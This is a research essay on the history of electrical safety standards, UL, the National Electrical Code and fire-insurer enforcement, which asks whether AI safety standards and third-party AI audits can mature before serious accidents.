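# Whether AI safety standards can mature before accidents: evidence from electrical safety

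## The question, and the electrical safety system in outline

Electrical safety in the United States depends on a group of mostly private institutions. In 1881 fire insurers in New York adopted a standard for electric light wires, the earliest forerunner of today's rules. A Chicago laboratory backed by insurers' money began testing electrical products in 1894. In 1897 a conference of insurers, electrical companies, engineers and architects produced the National Electrical Code, the wiring rules that American states and cities still adopt as law. By 1923 the laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), was issuing about fifty million safety labels a month.

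Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Mises Daily's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996) presents UL as an "unsung hero of the market economy", a private firm that keeps people safe. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) describes standards as following the damage. Mark Earley, who was for thirty years secretary of the committee that writes the Code, recounts that one group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered, and that the need for installation rules was then obvious.

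Both sides can cite the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, which gave much of the American public its first sight of electric lighting on a large scale. Earley writes that the jute facade of the fair's electrical display frequently caught fire, which drew attention to the need for standards. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire, thanks in part to inspections by UL's founder. Both accounts can be true if the fires were small, and *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, suggests that they were. It also reports that in 1892, before the public arrived, the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, with the Great Chicago Fire of 1871 in mind. This fits neither side's case neatly, because the insurers were cautious about the new technology before the fair opened, but their caution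 came from a disaster that predated electric lighting in the city.

Which lesson is right matters for artificial intelligence (AI). If safety standards mature only after serious harm, governments and developers can do little in advance except prepare to learn quickly, and that offers little protection if a single accident could be very large. If private institutions can set good standards before accidents happen, it would be useful to know which of their features made this possible and whether the AI field has them. But both lessons are too broad to be right or wrong as stated, because "standards" and "before accidents" can each mean several things.

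### Standards, codes, certification and accreditation

A standard is a written, agreed set of requirements or test methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe to explain two types. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for checking it, and leaves the choice of material to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so a manufacturer cannot comply with a stainless steel pipe, even one that withstands the pressure. Carnahan and Phelps favour performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. But a performance standard needs a test that measures the property in question, which is easy for a pipe's resistance to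 pressure.

A code is a standard written so that a government can adopt it as law. The usual example is the National Electrical Code. It has no legal status of its own because a technical association writes it, as Jim Lynett, an official of the insurers' National Board, explained in a 1950 account that appears in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). The Code binds an electrician only where a city, state or other public body has adopted it.

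Someone must then establish whether a product meets the standard. Testing produces data, but someone still has to judge whether the product complies. The manufacturer can make that judgment itself, in a supplier's declaration, or an independent body can make it through certification, which often takes the form of a label. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, penalties deter bad products, or someone can remove those products from the market. Certification costs more and gives more confidence, because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure over the decision. Many schemes add surveillance, or repeat checks on the factory or on goods bought in shops. Accreditation is formal recognition that the testing or certifying body is itself competent and independent.

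A certificate covers only the hazards that its standard addresses. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot whose standard covers the cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still be dangerous. The first official test by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), in March 1894, was of an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, confirmed that it was fireproof but rejected it as an insulator. UL acknowledges that its work and that of other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where it proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a hazard that the fire test did not cover.

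A standards body can publish requirements and a certifier can withhold a label, but only a government can compel a company to comply or punish it for refusing. American regulators rely heavily on private testers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories to check products for use in workplaces, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products. The Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify radio transmitters and requires them to keep sampling the products afterwards. Regulators can also make a voluntary standard compulsory. In 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission made a UL standard on button batteries mandatory for the products that contain them.

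### Three American institutions

The fire insurers came first. An underwriter is an insurer, or an insurer's employee, who decides whether to cover a risk and at what price. Underwriters base these decisions on a loss record, the data on past accidents and their cost. American fire underwriters had organised into local boards and a National Board. Brearley's *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* begins the National Board's story in July 1866. The underwriters had a direct interest in wiring because they paid when a building burned, and a single city fire could bankrupt them. Earley notes that in the 1890s most electrical inspectors worked for the insurance industry and government inspectors were rare.

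UL's founder, Merrill, had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked as an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. He urged the Board to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before its release to the public, but the Board turned him down. The Chicago fair gave him a second chance, and two regional insurance organisations backed a small laboratory above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment. Merrill provides evidence for both sides of the question of whether safety standards can mature before accidents, because his later description of UL's growth is less forward-looking than his Boston proposal. In his introduction to *A Symbol of Safety*, Brearley's 1923 book on UL, he wrote that the laboratory had added no department until the need was clearly apparent, and had been too busy with present problems to speculate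 much about the future.

The third institution is the committee behind the National Electrical Code. Inspectors from the insurance boards formed the Underwriters' National Electric Association in 1893 and issued a national set of rules. A wider conference followed in 1896, and the Code appeared in 1897, recommended by delegates from nine associations, including those of architects, engineers, street railways and electric light companies. The National Fire Protection Association, a fire safety non-profit, has sponsored the Code since 1911.

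The three divided the work. The Code covers how to install wires and devices. UL's standards cover what a device must withstand, and a 1914 agreement left the technical suitability of devices to UL alone. The insurers gave owners a financial reason to care about either. The main dates, from Earley, Mike Holt Enterprises and UL's own histories, are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Thomas Edison produces a successful incandescent lamp |
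| 1881 | The New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopts a standard for electric light wires and lamps |
| 1882 | The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopts the New York rules; Edison's Pearl Street generating station opens in Manhattan |
| 1893 | Insurance inspectors publish a national code of wiring rules; the Chicago fair opens |
| 1894 | Merrill's laboratory issues its first test report |
| 1897 | The first National Electrical Code appears |
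| 1901 | Merrill incorporates the laboratory as Underwriters' Laboratories |
| 1906 | UL begins its label service |
| 1911 | The National Fire Protection Association takes over the Code |
| 1917 | UL separates financially from the National Board and lives on manufacturers' testing fees |

### Where rules come from, and what they come before

Electrical rules have had four origins, including accidents, calculation and laboratory tests. Accidents are the most familiar. In 2023, after a spate of e-bike fires, New York City required sellers to offer only e-bikes certified to UL standards. An example of calculation is in the 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, which advised installers to give a motor wires that could carry at least fifty per cent more current than its rating, because users would inevitably overload the motor at times. Anyone who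 knew motors could work this out before any fire occurred. Laboratory tests have also led to rules. UL and its partners began a study of building columns in a furnace in 1910 and published it in 1919, and it produced the temperature curve that fire laboratories still use.

The need for uniformity is easier to overlook because it has little to do with danger. A single code would have helped electric light companies even if wiring had posed no fire risk. By 1896 five incompatible electrical codes were in circulation, and the president of the companies' association complained at that year's National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules that firms like his often had to throw out large stocks of material that inspectors no longer accepted.

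An accident-driven rule is one adopted because the kind of harm it addresses had already happened in use. An anticipatory rule is one derived from calculation, laboratory tests or foresight before that kind of harm had happened. A rule prompted by a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is a borderline case that counts as anticipatory. Rules made purely for uniformity belong in neither group.

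Many rules came from both accidents and testing. City-wide fires gave UL its motive for testing columns, and furnace tests supplied the numbers. The order of events does not settle a rule's origin either, since a rule can follow a fire without being a response to it. For example, the 1897 Code's table of permitted currents allows a No. 14 copper wire, the smallest size for general indoor use, 16 amperes with weatherproof insulation but only 12 with rubber. According to the note beneath the table, the limit for rubber is lower because heat gradually ruins it, and expressly not "from fear" of setting the insulation alight. Worn insulation can cause a fire years later, but the stated reason concerns how the material ages. Without the note, a historian could easily have assumed that the rule was a response to fires in rubber-covered wires.

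The phrase "before accidents" can mean three things. The strictest is before the first incident, and American electrical rules do not meet it. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co complained that "many fires" from arc lights, the open-spark lamps that preceded Edison's bulb, had prejudiced insurers against electric lighting in general.

The record looks much better on the easier test of whether standards came before mass use. The New York insurers adopted their standard the year before Pearl Street opened, and the National Electrical Code was in print well before most American homes had electricity.

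The remaining sense is before a disaster, meaning an accident that kills many people or destroys property on a large scale. The Code was published six years before the Iroquois Theatre fire in Chicago in December 1903. That fire began when a stage light short-circuited and lit a muslin curtain, and it killed 602 people in less than fifteen minutes. Electricity only started the fire, while painted scenery, useless extinguishers and a faulty fire curtain did much to make it deadly. Still, the case is a reason not to treat publication as success. A standard can come before a disaster and fail to prevent it because its scope is too narrow or because nobody enforces it.

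### The same roles in AI

AI in late 2026 has counterparts to most of these parts, at very different stages of development. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, write their own safety frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, defines such a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. One company's protocols are not a standard in the sense used here, since no one else has agreed to them. Self-driving vehicles do have a standard, UL 4600, which comes from UL's own standards organisation. The counterpart to the testing laboratory is third-party assessment, a loose term for any audit, evaluation or verification of an AI system or developer by an outside body. Most current activity is in third-party assessment, and legislatures are driving much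 of it. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits, and that a federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year. The auditors would be independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government selects to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. California's SB 813 grew from a related idea, which Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described as voluntary testing in return for some legal immunity. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that SB 813's sponsor agreed in June to align it with a second bill, AB 1405. The incentive in these schemes is a legal duty or some legal immunity, whereas a building owner in the 1890s had to satisfy a fire insurer. It is uncertain whether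 legal incentives can replace the insurer's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and points to a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

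## What the first wiring rules were based on

On 19 October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted seven rules for electric lighting and a list of what applicants had to submit before using it. The text gives little explanation. The rule on arc lamps states its purpose, which was to stop sparks and bits of carbon from falling, but none of the rules mentions a past fire. Their origins have to be inferred from the fires of the preceding months, what newspapers and manufacturers wrote at the time, and the physics of each hazard.

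### The fires that came first

Two kinds of electric lamp were in use in the early 1880s. In an arc lamp, current crosses a gap between two carbon rods, and the burning tips give off a very bright light. In an incandescent lamp, such as Edison's, current heats a thin thread of carbon inside a sealed glass bulb. Arc lighting was the bigger business at the time.

New York's insurers were already worried in the spring of 1881. On 5 May the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* reported an accident that, according to its headline, had "Excited the Apprehensions of Insurance Men". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes a letter Edison wrote to the Board the next day, saying his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". This suggests that the Board was looking into electric lighting at least five months before it adopted any rules.

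In August fire broke out at the electrical exhibition in Paris. The New York Herald's *Electric Fire* (1881) attributed a fire in the reading room to badly fitted incandescent lights. Charles Batchelor, Edison's representative in Paris, described what was probably the same fire in a letter to Sherburne Blake Eaton of 25 August 1881, and blamed Lane-Fox lamps, a rival make. The London *Observer* later reported four fires in the building and attributed them all to overloaded wires. A Utah newspaper reprinted that report in *Is the Electric Light Dangerous*, along with news that burning carbon had fallen from a lamp in the British Museum's library and burned a hole in a book.

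The worst fire came on the night of 12 October, a week before the New York rules. It trapped workers on the upper floors of a Philadelphia textile mill and killed nine people. PhillyHistory's *The Randolph Mill Fire* (2016) describes locked front doors and a five-storey building with no fire escapes, three years after a law had required them. The inquest blamed the "improperly constructed and inefficiently managed apparatus for lighting the building", but the verdict, as PhillyHistory quotes it, does not specify the kind of lighting. The link to electricity comes from the Utah newspaper, which reported evidence at the inquest that some of the mill's electric lights had dropped sparks and that there was no other probable source of the fire, though it added that this conclusion might be wrong.

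Histories of the National Electrical Code tend to cite different evidence, 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills, or about 35 per cent. The source of this figure is obscure, and accounts differ on what was counted. Joe Tedesco, a consultant on the Code, reproduces a history in which an unnamed insurer reports 23 fires in 65 mills by 1881. In Earley's version, a group of insurers found fires in 23 of the 65 mills it covered. *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* gives at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of 1881. Twenty-three fires could have happened in fewer than 23 mills, and the 65 could be all the mills an insurer covered or only those with electric light. A count up to the end of December could also include fires after New York had adopted its rules. Without the insurer's own report, the figure supports the general point that electrical fires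 in mills were common, but it cannot establish the rate or what the New York underwriters knew in October.

Better evidence that fires prompted the rules comes from people writing at the time. In December 1881, London's Pall Mall Gazette reported in *The Dangers of the Electric Light* that repeated fires in the United States had led various boards of underwriters to take "very stringent action". A month later, Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #1* complained about arc-light fires and predicted that New York's rules would probably become national. The prediction was right. The Boston underwriters issued similar rules a month after the National Board adopted New York's, according to Mike Holt Enterprises. The complaint deserves more caution, because the company was selling the alternative to the arc lamp. Overheated wires, which any system could have, had caused the Paris fires.

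### The seven rules

The numbering below follows the Mike Holt Enterprises transcription. Another transcription, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, groups the same requirements under five headings. "Calculation" in the table includes reasoning from the known behaviour of electricity, with or without numbers.

| Rule | Likeliest origin | Evidence for that origin |
|---|---|---|
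| 1. Wires with 50 per cent more conductivity than the lights need | Calculation | Good for the method, none for the figure of 50 |
| 2. Thorough insulation, with a double coating | Accidents | General reports of fires from stray current |
| 3. Wires fastened at set distances from each other and from metal | Accidents | Good for the hazard, none for the distances |
| 4. Protection where wires pass through walls and floors | Accidents | Thin: one press report, a year later |
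| 5. Enclosed arc lamps | Accidents | Strong |
| 6. Insulated chandeliers | Calculation | Thin: mainly the absence of any known fire |
| 7. A shut-off where the supply enters the building | Calculation | Fair |

Nothing in the text suggests that the rules were based on a laboratory test. The Board probably wasn't aiming for uniformity either, since it had no earlier American standard to match.

Thomas Henry Day, who worked for an association of New England insurers, later taught insurance students that nearly all electrical fire precautions come down to adequate conductivity and efficient insulation (Day, 1918, *Electrical Fire Hazards*). His summary also fits most of the 1881 rules. The first rule deals with conductivity. A current *I* in a wire of resistance *R* produces heat at the rate *I*²*R*. A thicker wire with fifty per cent more conductivity has two-thirds of the resistance, so it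 produces a third less heat at the same current. The current could then rise by about 22 per cent before the thicker wire produced as much heat as the thinner one at its normal load.

The Paris fires had shown the danger of undersized wire, and the underwriters may well have had them in mind. But the rule was a calculation in which the installer worked out what the lights needed and added half. The size of that margin looks like a judgment. The Pall Mall Gazette wanted it twice as large, to allow for wear and weak points, and offered no more measurements in support than the Board did.

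Insulation keeps current inside the wire. Where it fails, current can escape into metalwork or another wire and heat whatever it passes through. The *Gazette* was referring to this hazard when it wrote of American fires from current "getting loose". The second rule required a double coating of "some approved material" but did not specify how a material would be approved. Applicants had to send the Board at least three feet of the wire they planned to use, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. The closest thing to a fire test of insulation that year was a sales demonstration after the fire in Paris, when Batchelor held one of Edison's covered wires in a flame to show a delegation of officials and scientists that it would not burn.

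The third rule required wires to be 2½ inches apart for incandescent lights and 8 inches apart for arc lights, and both kinds to be 8 inches from other wires or metal. Arc circuits ran at much higher voltages, which presumably explains the larger gap. The danger was that a lighting wire would touch a thinner one, such as a telephone wire, and send enough current through it to make it red-hot along its whole length. This had happened in New York, where, according to the *Gazette*, stray lighting current had repeatedly destroyed the city's fire-alarm circuits and burned out their magnets. In *Regarding the danger from fire in Electric Lighting* (1882), Edison's colleague Francis Upton cited further news reports of lighting wires touching telephone lines to recommend Edison's underground cables. Fall River, a Massachusetts mill town, went further than the underwriters and had banned overhead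 electric light wires by February 1882, according to Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #3*.

A wire inside a wall or floor can rub against a pipe or a nail where nobody will see the damage. The fourth rule therefore required installers to secure such wires against contact with metal, in a way that the Board's inspector approved. The argument that an accident prompted this rule relies on the Waikato Times's *The Electric Light and the Insurance Companies* (1882), a New Zealand reprint of a press summary of the British rules. According to the summary, neglect of a similar precaution seems to have caused serious fires in Philadelphia. The summary does not date those fires, so they may have happened after New York adopted the rule.

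The fifth rule has the clearest link to accidents. Arc lamps shed sparks and glowing fragments of carbon, as the British Museum had discovered. The Board prohibited open arc lights and required glass globes with closed bottoms. In mills, shop windows and other places with flammable material, the lamps also needed chimneys with spark arrestors. The Board may have mentioned mills because nine people had died in the Philadelphia mill fire a week earlier, but this could be a coincidence, since mills were natural customers for arc lighting. Connecticut Explored's *The Bright Lights of Willimantic* describes managers at a Connecticut mill company following the progress of one arc system as early as 1878. The Board had also been hearing about electrical fires since at least May, so the Philadelphia fire cannot have been its only reason to act.

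Rule six required the metal frame of a chandelier to be insulated and covered like a wire. Current from a damaged wire can pass through a bare frame into the ceiling or, if the chandelier was converted from gas, into the gas pipes. None of the contemporary reports mentions a chandelier fire. Rule six follows easily from rule two, and the underwriters did not need a new accident to think of it.

The seventh rule applied to buildings that drew their electricity from somewhere else. They had to have a shut-off where the supply entered, and occupants had to turn the supply off when the lights were not in use. The *Gazette* explained that firemen entering a burning house might touch a broken live wire. If the building had its own generator, someone could stop the engine, but stopping a distant one would put a whole district in the dark. The newspaper described the danger to firemen as a possibility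 and gave no case of it. This rule anticipated future conditions more than the other six did, as Edison's Pearl Street station had not yet opened.

The New York rules left out the fuse, a piece of soft metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current grows too large, although Edison already had one. Dyer and Martin's 1910 biography, in a passage reprinted by Sciensity (2013), relates that he had foreseen an "absolute necessity" for devices against excess current, and that several of his earliest lighting inventions addressed the problem. This fits poorly with the assurance he gave the Board in May 1881. *Bulletin #3* gave wire gauges for his "safety catch plugs", as he called fuses, four months after the rules came out.

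Engineers understood the danger of excess current before the fires made insurers take notice. Dyer and Martin write that the underwriters' experts studied the question for a long time alongside Edison and other manufacturers, and that the results went into the insurance rules. In 1881 that expertise had not spread far. A month after New York acted, an insurance man in California was due to address the state's underwriters on the hazard of electric lighting, a subject he knew nothing about. In *Letter from Edw N D Payne to Thomas Alva Edison*, Payne asked Edison for information. Edison noted on the back that he could have whatever he needed.

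### The British rules of 1882

Britain had fewer electric lights and reacted to deaths as well as fires. In late 1881 a labourer named Dimmock died after touching an uninsulated wire on a garden wall at Hatfield House, a country house north of London. About a year earlier a similar accident had killed someone aboard the ship *Livadia* on its way from Glasgow to the Black Sea. The *Gazette* cited both deaths when it urged British fire insurers to copy the New York rules at once.

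Within two months, in February 1882, an insurer called the Phoenix Fire Office published a report on electric lighting by its technical officer, Musgrave Heaphy, with a set of wiring rules as an appendix, according to IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*. Heaphy's 1910 obituary, reproduced in Grace's Guide's *Musgrave Heaphy*, calls the Phoenix rules the first wiring code for preventing fires. New York's rules were four months older, so the Phoenix rules could only have been the first in Britain.

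In 1885 Heaphy inspected arc lamps used for scenic effects at Her Majesty's Theatre in London. He told the insurers, in *Reports made by Musgrave Heaphy on the installation of arc lighting*, that nobody in Britain had tried this before and that the same use of electricity had set scenery alight at the Star Theatre in New York the previous year. A precaution based on that warning would be accident-driven in the sense used here, but it could be in place before Britain had such a fire. A country or company that adopts a technology late can study accidents elsewhere and take precautions before it has similar ones.

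The engineers followed the insurers. On 11 May 1882 the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee of eighteen, including the physicist Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. IET, the Society's successor, says accidents prompted this. The committee was to investigate fires caused by poor lighting installations and devise rules to prevent them. It reported six weeks later, in June. IET counts 19 rules: five on dynamos (generators), nine on wiring, two on lamps and three on danger to persons. The text in the Society's *Rules and Regulations* is dated 21 June 1882 but has 21 rules, two of them on danger to persons. It may be the version the Society printed in 1883, which IET says differed from the first.

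That text contains much more engineering than New York's. It requires fuses, described as "of the very essence of safety", and wires thick enough to stay below 150°F. A wire that feels warm in ordinary use is too thin, and the owner should replace it. Installers may not use gas or water pipes to complete a circuit. Bare wires must clear rooftops by seven feet and cross streets high enough for fire escapes to pass beneath, and indoor wires need a hard casing where rats or mice might gnaw them. In the preamble, the committee attributes the chief dangers to the "ignorance and inexperience" of suppliers and fitters, and to leaks, bad joints and excess resistance that only electrical measurement can detect. The rule requiring lanterns around arc lamps resembles New York's and was probably also a response to falling carbon. The limits on temperature and current seem to draw on knowledge of how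 circuits behave. The committee had six weeks, which left little time for new experiments, so its members were probably writing down what they already knew.

The rules on danger to persons set voltage limits, which New York's rules lacked. No one indoors could be exposed to more than 60 volts of alternating current, and no two points in a room could differ by more than 200 volts. A house with more than 200 volts needed an outside switch that could cut off the supply, much like the shut-off New York already required. The accidents at Hatfield and on the *Livadia* are the obvious motive, although the rules give no basis for the figures of 60 and 200. New York's rules never mention electric shock, probably because they were written by fire insurers, who paid for burned buildings but not for deaths from shock. The Society's committee had no such financial stake, and it covered shock even though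 its title mentions only fire risks.

### Whether the rules came before or after accidents

Neither country's rules meet the strictest test, which is to precede every accident. New York's rules followed at least one fire, which alarmed its insurers in May 1881, and the British rules on electric shock followed at least two deaths.

The first wiring rules came very early in the adoption of electric light. A reliable total of buildings with electric light in 1881 or 1882 is hard to find, but individual cases suggest the scale. Edison's first installation on land, at the New York printers Hinds, Ketcham & Co., dates from January 1881, according to ETHW, an online history of engineering. A year later his company could still list new customers by name in its bulletins, including a cotton mill in Lowell, a wholesale grocer and a locomotive works. Workmen had laid six or seven miles of underground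 mains in lower Manhattan for a station that was not yet running. In Britain, Grace's Guide dates the first electrically lit street, in Newcastle, to 1879. In December 1881 the *Gazette* still described electric lighting in Britain as "in its infancy", with many companies about to ask Parliament for powers to lay wires.

Whether the New York rules came before a disaster depends on what started the Philadelphia mill fire. If it was the mill's electric lamps, the Board acted a week after an electrical fire had killed nine people, although locked doors and missing fire escapes account for much of the death toll. Otherwise, the rules came before any electrical fire on that scale in the record described here.

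The rules could come so early because early installations failed so often. Suppose the 65 New England mills all had electric light and about a third of them caught fire. At that rate, any ten installations would have had a 99 per cent chance of at least one fire, and insurers could learn what went wrong from a handful of buildings. If the risk had been one in a thousand, the 65 mills would have had a 94 per cent chance of no fires, and insurers would have had to rely mostly on the engineers' reasoning. AI insurers and standards writers can likewise learn from failures that show up within a few dozen deployments, but for rarer failures they would depend much more on what engineers can work out in advance.

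## How fire insurers enforced wiring rules

Members of the New York Board of Fire Underwriters could refuse to insure a building with bad wiring, raise the price of cover or cancel the policy. The Board had no power to fine anyone, but its members' powers gave a private rule some of the force of law wherever an owner could not afford to go uninsured.

### From application to cancellation

The New York Board's rules, the practice of New England's factory insurers and a 1909 textbook together show most of the process, though no single insurer left a full account of it.

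Enforcement began before installation, when owners who wanted electric light had to apply to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters for permission. The Board asked for a sample of the wire, a certificate of its capacity, the number and kind of lamps, and an electrician's estimate of the electricity they would need. It also asked where the electricity would be generated and whether the current would return through a wire or through the ground. Applications went to the secretary of the Board's Committee on Police and Origin of Fires, so the people who handled applications for new wiring probably also heard about fires caused by earlier wiring.

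An inspector then examined the work. The 1881 rules told installers to place wires where the Board's surveyors could inspect them "thoroughly and easily". By May 1883, the Board was putting its approval in writing. Edison asked that month for a copy of the form it used when passing an electric light company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*). The rules do not mention a discount for good work. Approval was presumably a condition of keeping the policy, and wiring affected the premium only as part of the building's general condition.

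Wiring that passed in one year could be dangerous the next, as insulation wore out and owners added lamps, so insurers had to reinspect it. The Yale economist Zartman explained in *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909) that an inspector working for one company could do little about a fault, because rival companies were eager to insure the building as it stood and even a reasonable request would annoy the owner. Insurers therefore set up joint inspection bureaus. A bureau could afford experts, and an owner who ignored its recommendations lost the policies of all the member companies at once. Zartman reports that insurers had lost money on some kinds of building at any rate owners would pay, but then made a profit on them at lower rates.

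The insurers also found a way to bind electricians, with whom they had no contract. In their *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*, the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies printed two clauses for mill owners to put in their wiring contracts. One required all work to follow the National Electrical Code, and the other required all fittings to come from the insurers' approved list. A contractor who violated either clause would be in breach of contract with the owner. The insurers revised the list every quarter and promised special approval for any reliable device not yet on it, so they could keep up with new products without rewriting the Code.

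### Why a safer building was worth a discount

The price of insurance follows a simple formula:

premium = (probability of loss × size of loss) + expenses and margin

The part in brackets is the expected loss, which is the insurer's average yearly payout across many similar buildings. Zartman's example is a factory with an expected loss of $0.825 a year for every $100 of cover. Insurers paid out about 55 per cent of their premium income for losses, and the rest went to commissions, salaries, offices, taxes and profit. The full rate was therefore $0.825 divided by 0.55, or $1.50. The owner would pay $1,500 a year for $100,000 of cover, including $825 for expected losses.

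If better wiring cut the chance of a fire by a fifth, the expected loss would fall by $165 a year, and the insurer could lower the premium by that much and earn the same margin. If the better wiring cost an extra $1,000 and lasted twenty years, the owner would have to set aside $50 a year to replace it and pay $60 a year in interest at 6 per cent. The discount would cover both and leave the owner $55 a year.

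Owners could plan on this basis only if they knew the discount in advance. Many insurers used rating schedules, which started with the rate for a standard building, added charges for defects and subtracted credits for safety features. Zartman writes that an owner could look up how much a brick wall around an elevator shaft would save on insurance before deciding whether to build it.

But the charges and credits were mostly educated guesses. A committee of four drafted one of the leading schedules, the Universal Mercantile, and revised it over several rounds of comments from other rating experts. According to Zartman, no fire insurance rate of the time had a statistical basis. Competition distorted prices further. An insurer's offices and staff cost the same whether or not it insured a particular factory, so it could cut the $1.50 rate to $1.00 and still make a small profit. An owner who bargained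 well could save $500 on $100,000 of cover without improving anything, about three times what the better wiring would save. Local agents, who lived on commission, also lost income whenever a safer building got a lower rate.

Zartman uses automatic sprinklers to illustrate another problem with new safety devices. Nobody could know what discount sprinklers deserved until owners had used them for years, but few owners would install them without a discount. He predicted that fire insurance companies would never take the lead in rewarding better construction, although a group of New England insurers had already been doing much the same thing for decades.

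### The factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen and his associates in Providence, Rhode Island, founded an insurance company owned by the mill owners it covered. Members of such a company, known as a factory mutual, paid a deposit, received dividends if losses were low, and could be charged more if losses were high. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, claimed that these were the only insurers he knew of whose main purpose was to prevent fires rather than to compensate for them. He ran one of the largest, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual. Around 1850, when Atkinson was placing insurance for a cotton mill, the president of an ordinary Boston insurer joked to him that the company would cheaply insure mills "to burn up" but would not insure them against fire at any price.

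Mutual ownership alone did not produce strict inspection. When Atkinson became president in 1878, officers visited each mill about once a year, usually just before its policy ran out, and the company kept no tables of losses by type of mill. He introduced quarterly inspections and cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not be brought up to standard. The company still wrote more insurance in 1879 than in 1878, because it found better mills to insure instead. Later he told his fellow insurers that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, whatever they cost. Two insurers firmly opposed this, but within twenty years nearly every mill had sprinklers.

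Atkinson also reviewed about thirty years of fire reports. Broken lanterns had caused many of the fires, and he could not find a safe lantern in use in any mill. His company worked with a manufacturer on an affordable one, which took five years to perfect, and he reports no considerable loss from a faulty lantern afterwards. Setting rates from the same records was harder. He sorted the mills into ten classes and found that losses had come to over 60 per cent of premiums in one class and 10 per cent in another. He raised rates where losses were heavy. But only three of the classes contained enough mills to establish a reliable rule, since one big fire could distort the average of a small class for years.

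Electric light reached the mills soon after Atkinson saw it demonstrated in Antwerp in 1877. The first arc-light systems used bare wires, sometimes with one directly above another, and caused "very frequent fires" in their first year, but no very heavy loss. This fits the account of 23 fires in 65 New England mills, though the exact count is uncertain. Atkinson's experts wrote wiring rules, and by 1900 his company had not had a considerable loss that it could attribute to electricity. The rules probably deserve some of the credit, but sprinklers were spreading through the same mills and could put out an electrical fire before it grew. The company had also stopped insuring its worst mills. Its record is therefore good evidence for the combination of selection, inspection and protection, but weaker evidence for the wiring rules alone.

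Members saved a good deal of money. In 1850 the Boston company's rates ran from 0.4 per cent of the sum insured for some storehouses to 1.5 per cent for certain mills. Atkinson understood that the mutuals had set their rates at three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged, which implies an ordinary rate of 2 per cent for the mills that paid most. For the 1880s, *Popular Science Monthly* gave a mutual rate of two-sevenths of 1 per cent. At those two rates, the yearly bill for $100,000 of cover would have fallen from $2,000 to about $286. Little of that saving could have come from wiring rules, since the mutuals were well established before any mill had electric light.

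Atkinson thought the model unsafe for crowded city districts, where a careful owner could have a dangerous neighbour. Inspection also did not always change how owners behaved. Outside the mutuals, he found worthless fire hose that owners had hung up only to satisfy "the insurance man".

### The Chicago fair

The World's Columbian Exposition shows how much influence insurers could have before a new installation opened. In 1892 they worried most about the fair's Palace of Electricity, where builders had run untried electrical connections close to the jute facade. According to Underwriters Laboratories, their threat to refuse cover led Daniel Burnham, the fair's director of works, to strengthen its fire department and water supply and to plan stricter inspections. The Chicago underwriters had also brought in Merrill from Boston. He followed the fire patrols around the site and examined the wiring,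 exhibits and fire alarm system, and the insurers then agreed to write policies.

The threat worked partly because Burnham was still building. He needed the insurance, and changing his plans cost less than altering a finished building would have. UL's history may overstate its founder's role, but it attributes only part of the insurers' change of mind to his inspections.

The electrical fires during the fair were small. The worst fire of the 1893 season was in the Cold Storage Building, where twelve firemen died, most of them in falls when a smokestack collapsed. Investigators blamed the design of the smokestack. In July 1894, months after the fair had closed and squatters had moved in, another fire swept through the buildings. UL's history does not attribute either fire to wiring. Merrill's inspections may well have done what the insurers hired him to do, but fires at the site could also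 start in other ways.

### The charge that insurers ran a cartel

Insurers who agreed on inspections often also agreed on prices and agents' commissions. Critics considered them a trust that could charge whatever it liked. Michigan banned such agreements in 1883, and by July 1909 twenty-three states had "anti-compact" laws against them.

Zartman thought these laws were a mistake. He blamed much of the campaign for them on large manufacturers, who could bargain for low rates when insurers competed freely. He also argued that free competition between 1855 and 1865 had caused 46 of the 145 companies reporting to New York's insurance department to lose part of their capital, $1.5 million in total. An insurer in that position may not be able to pay after a large fire. He thought a lasting monopoly was impossible anyway, because in most states anyone with $100,000 in cash could start a fire insurance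 company and copy the established companies' printed rates.

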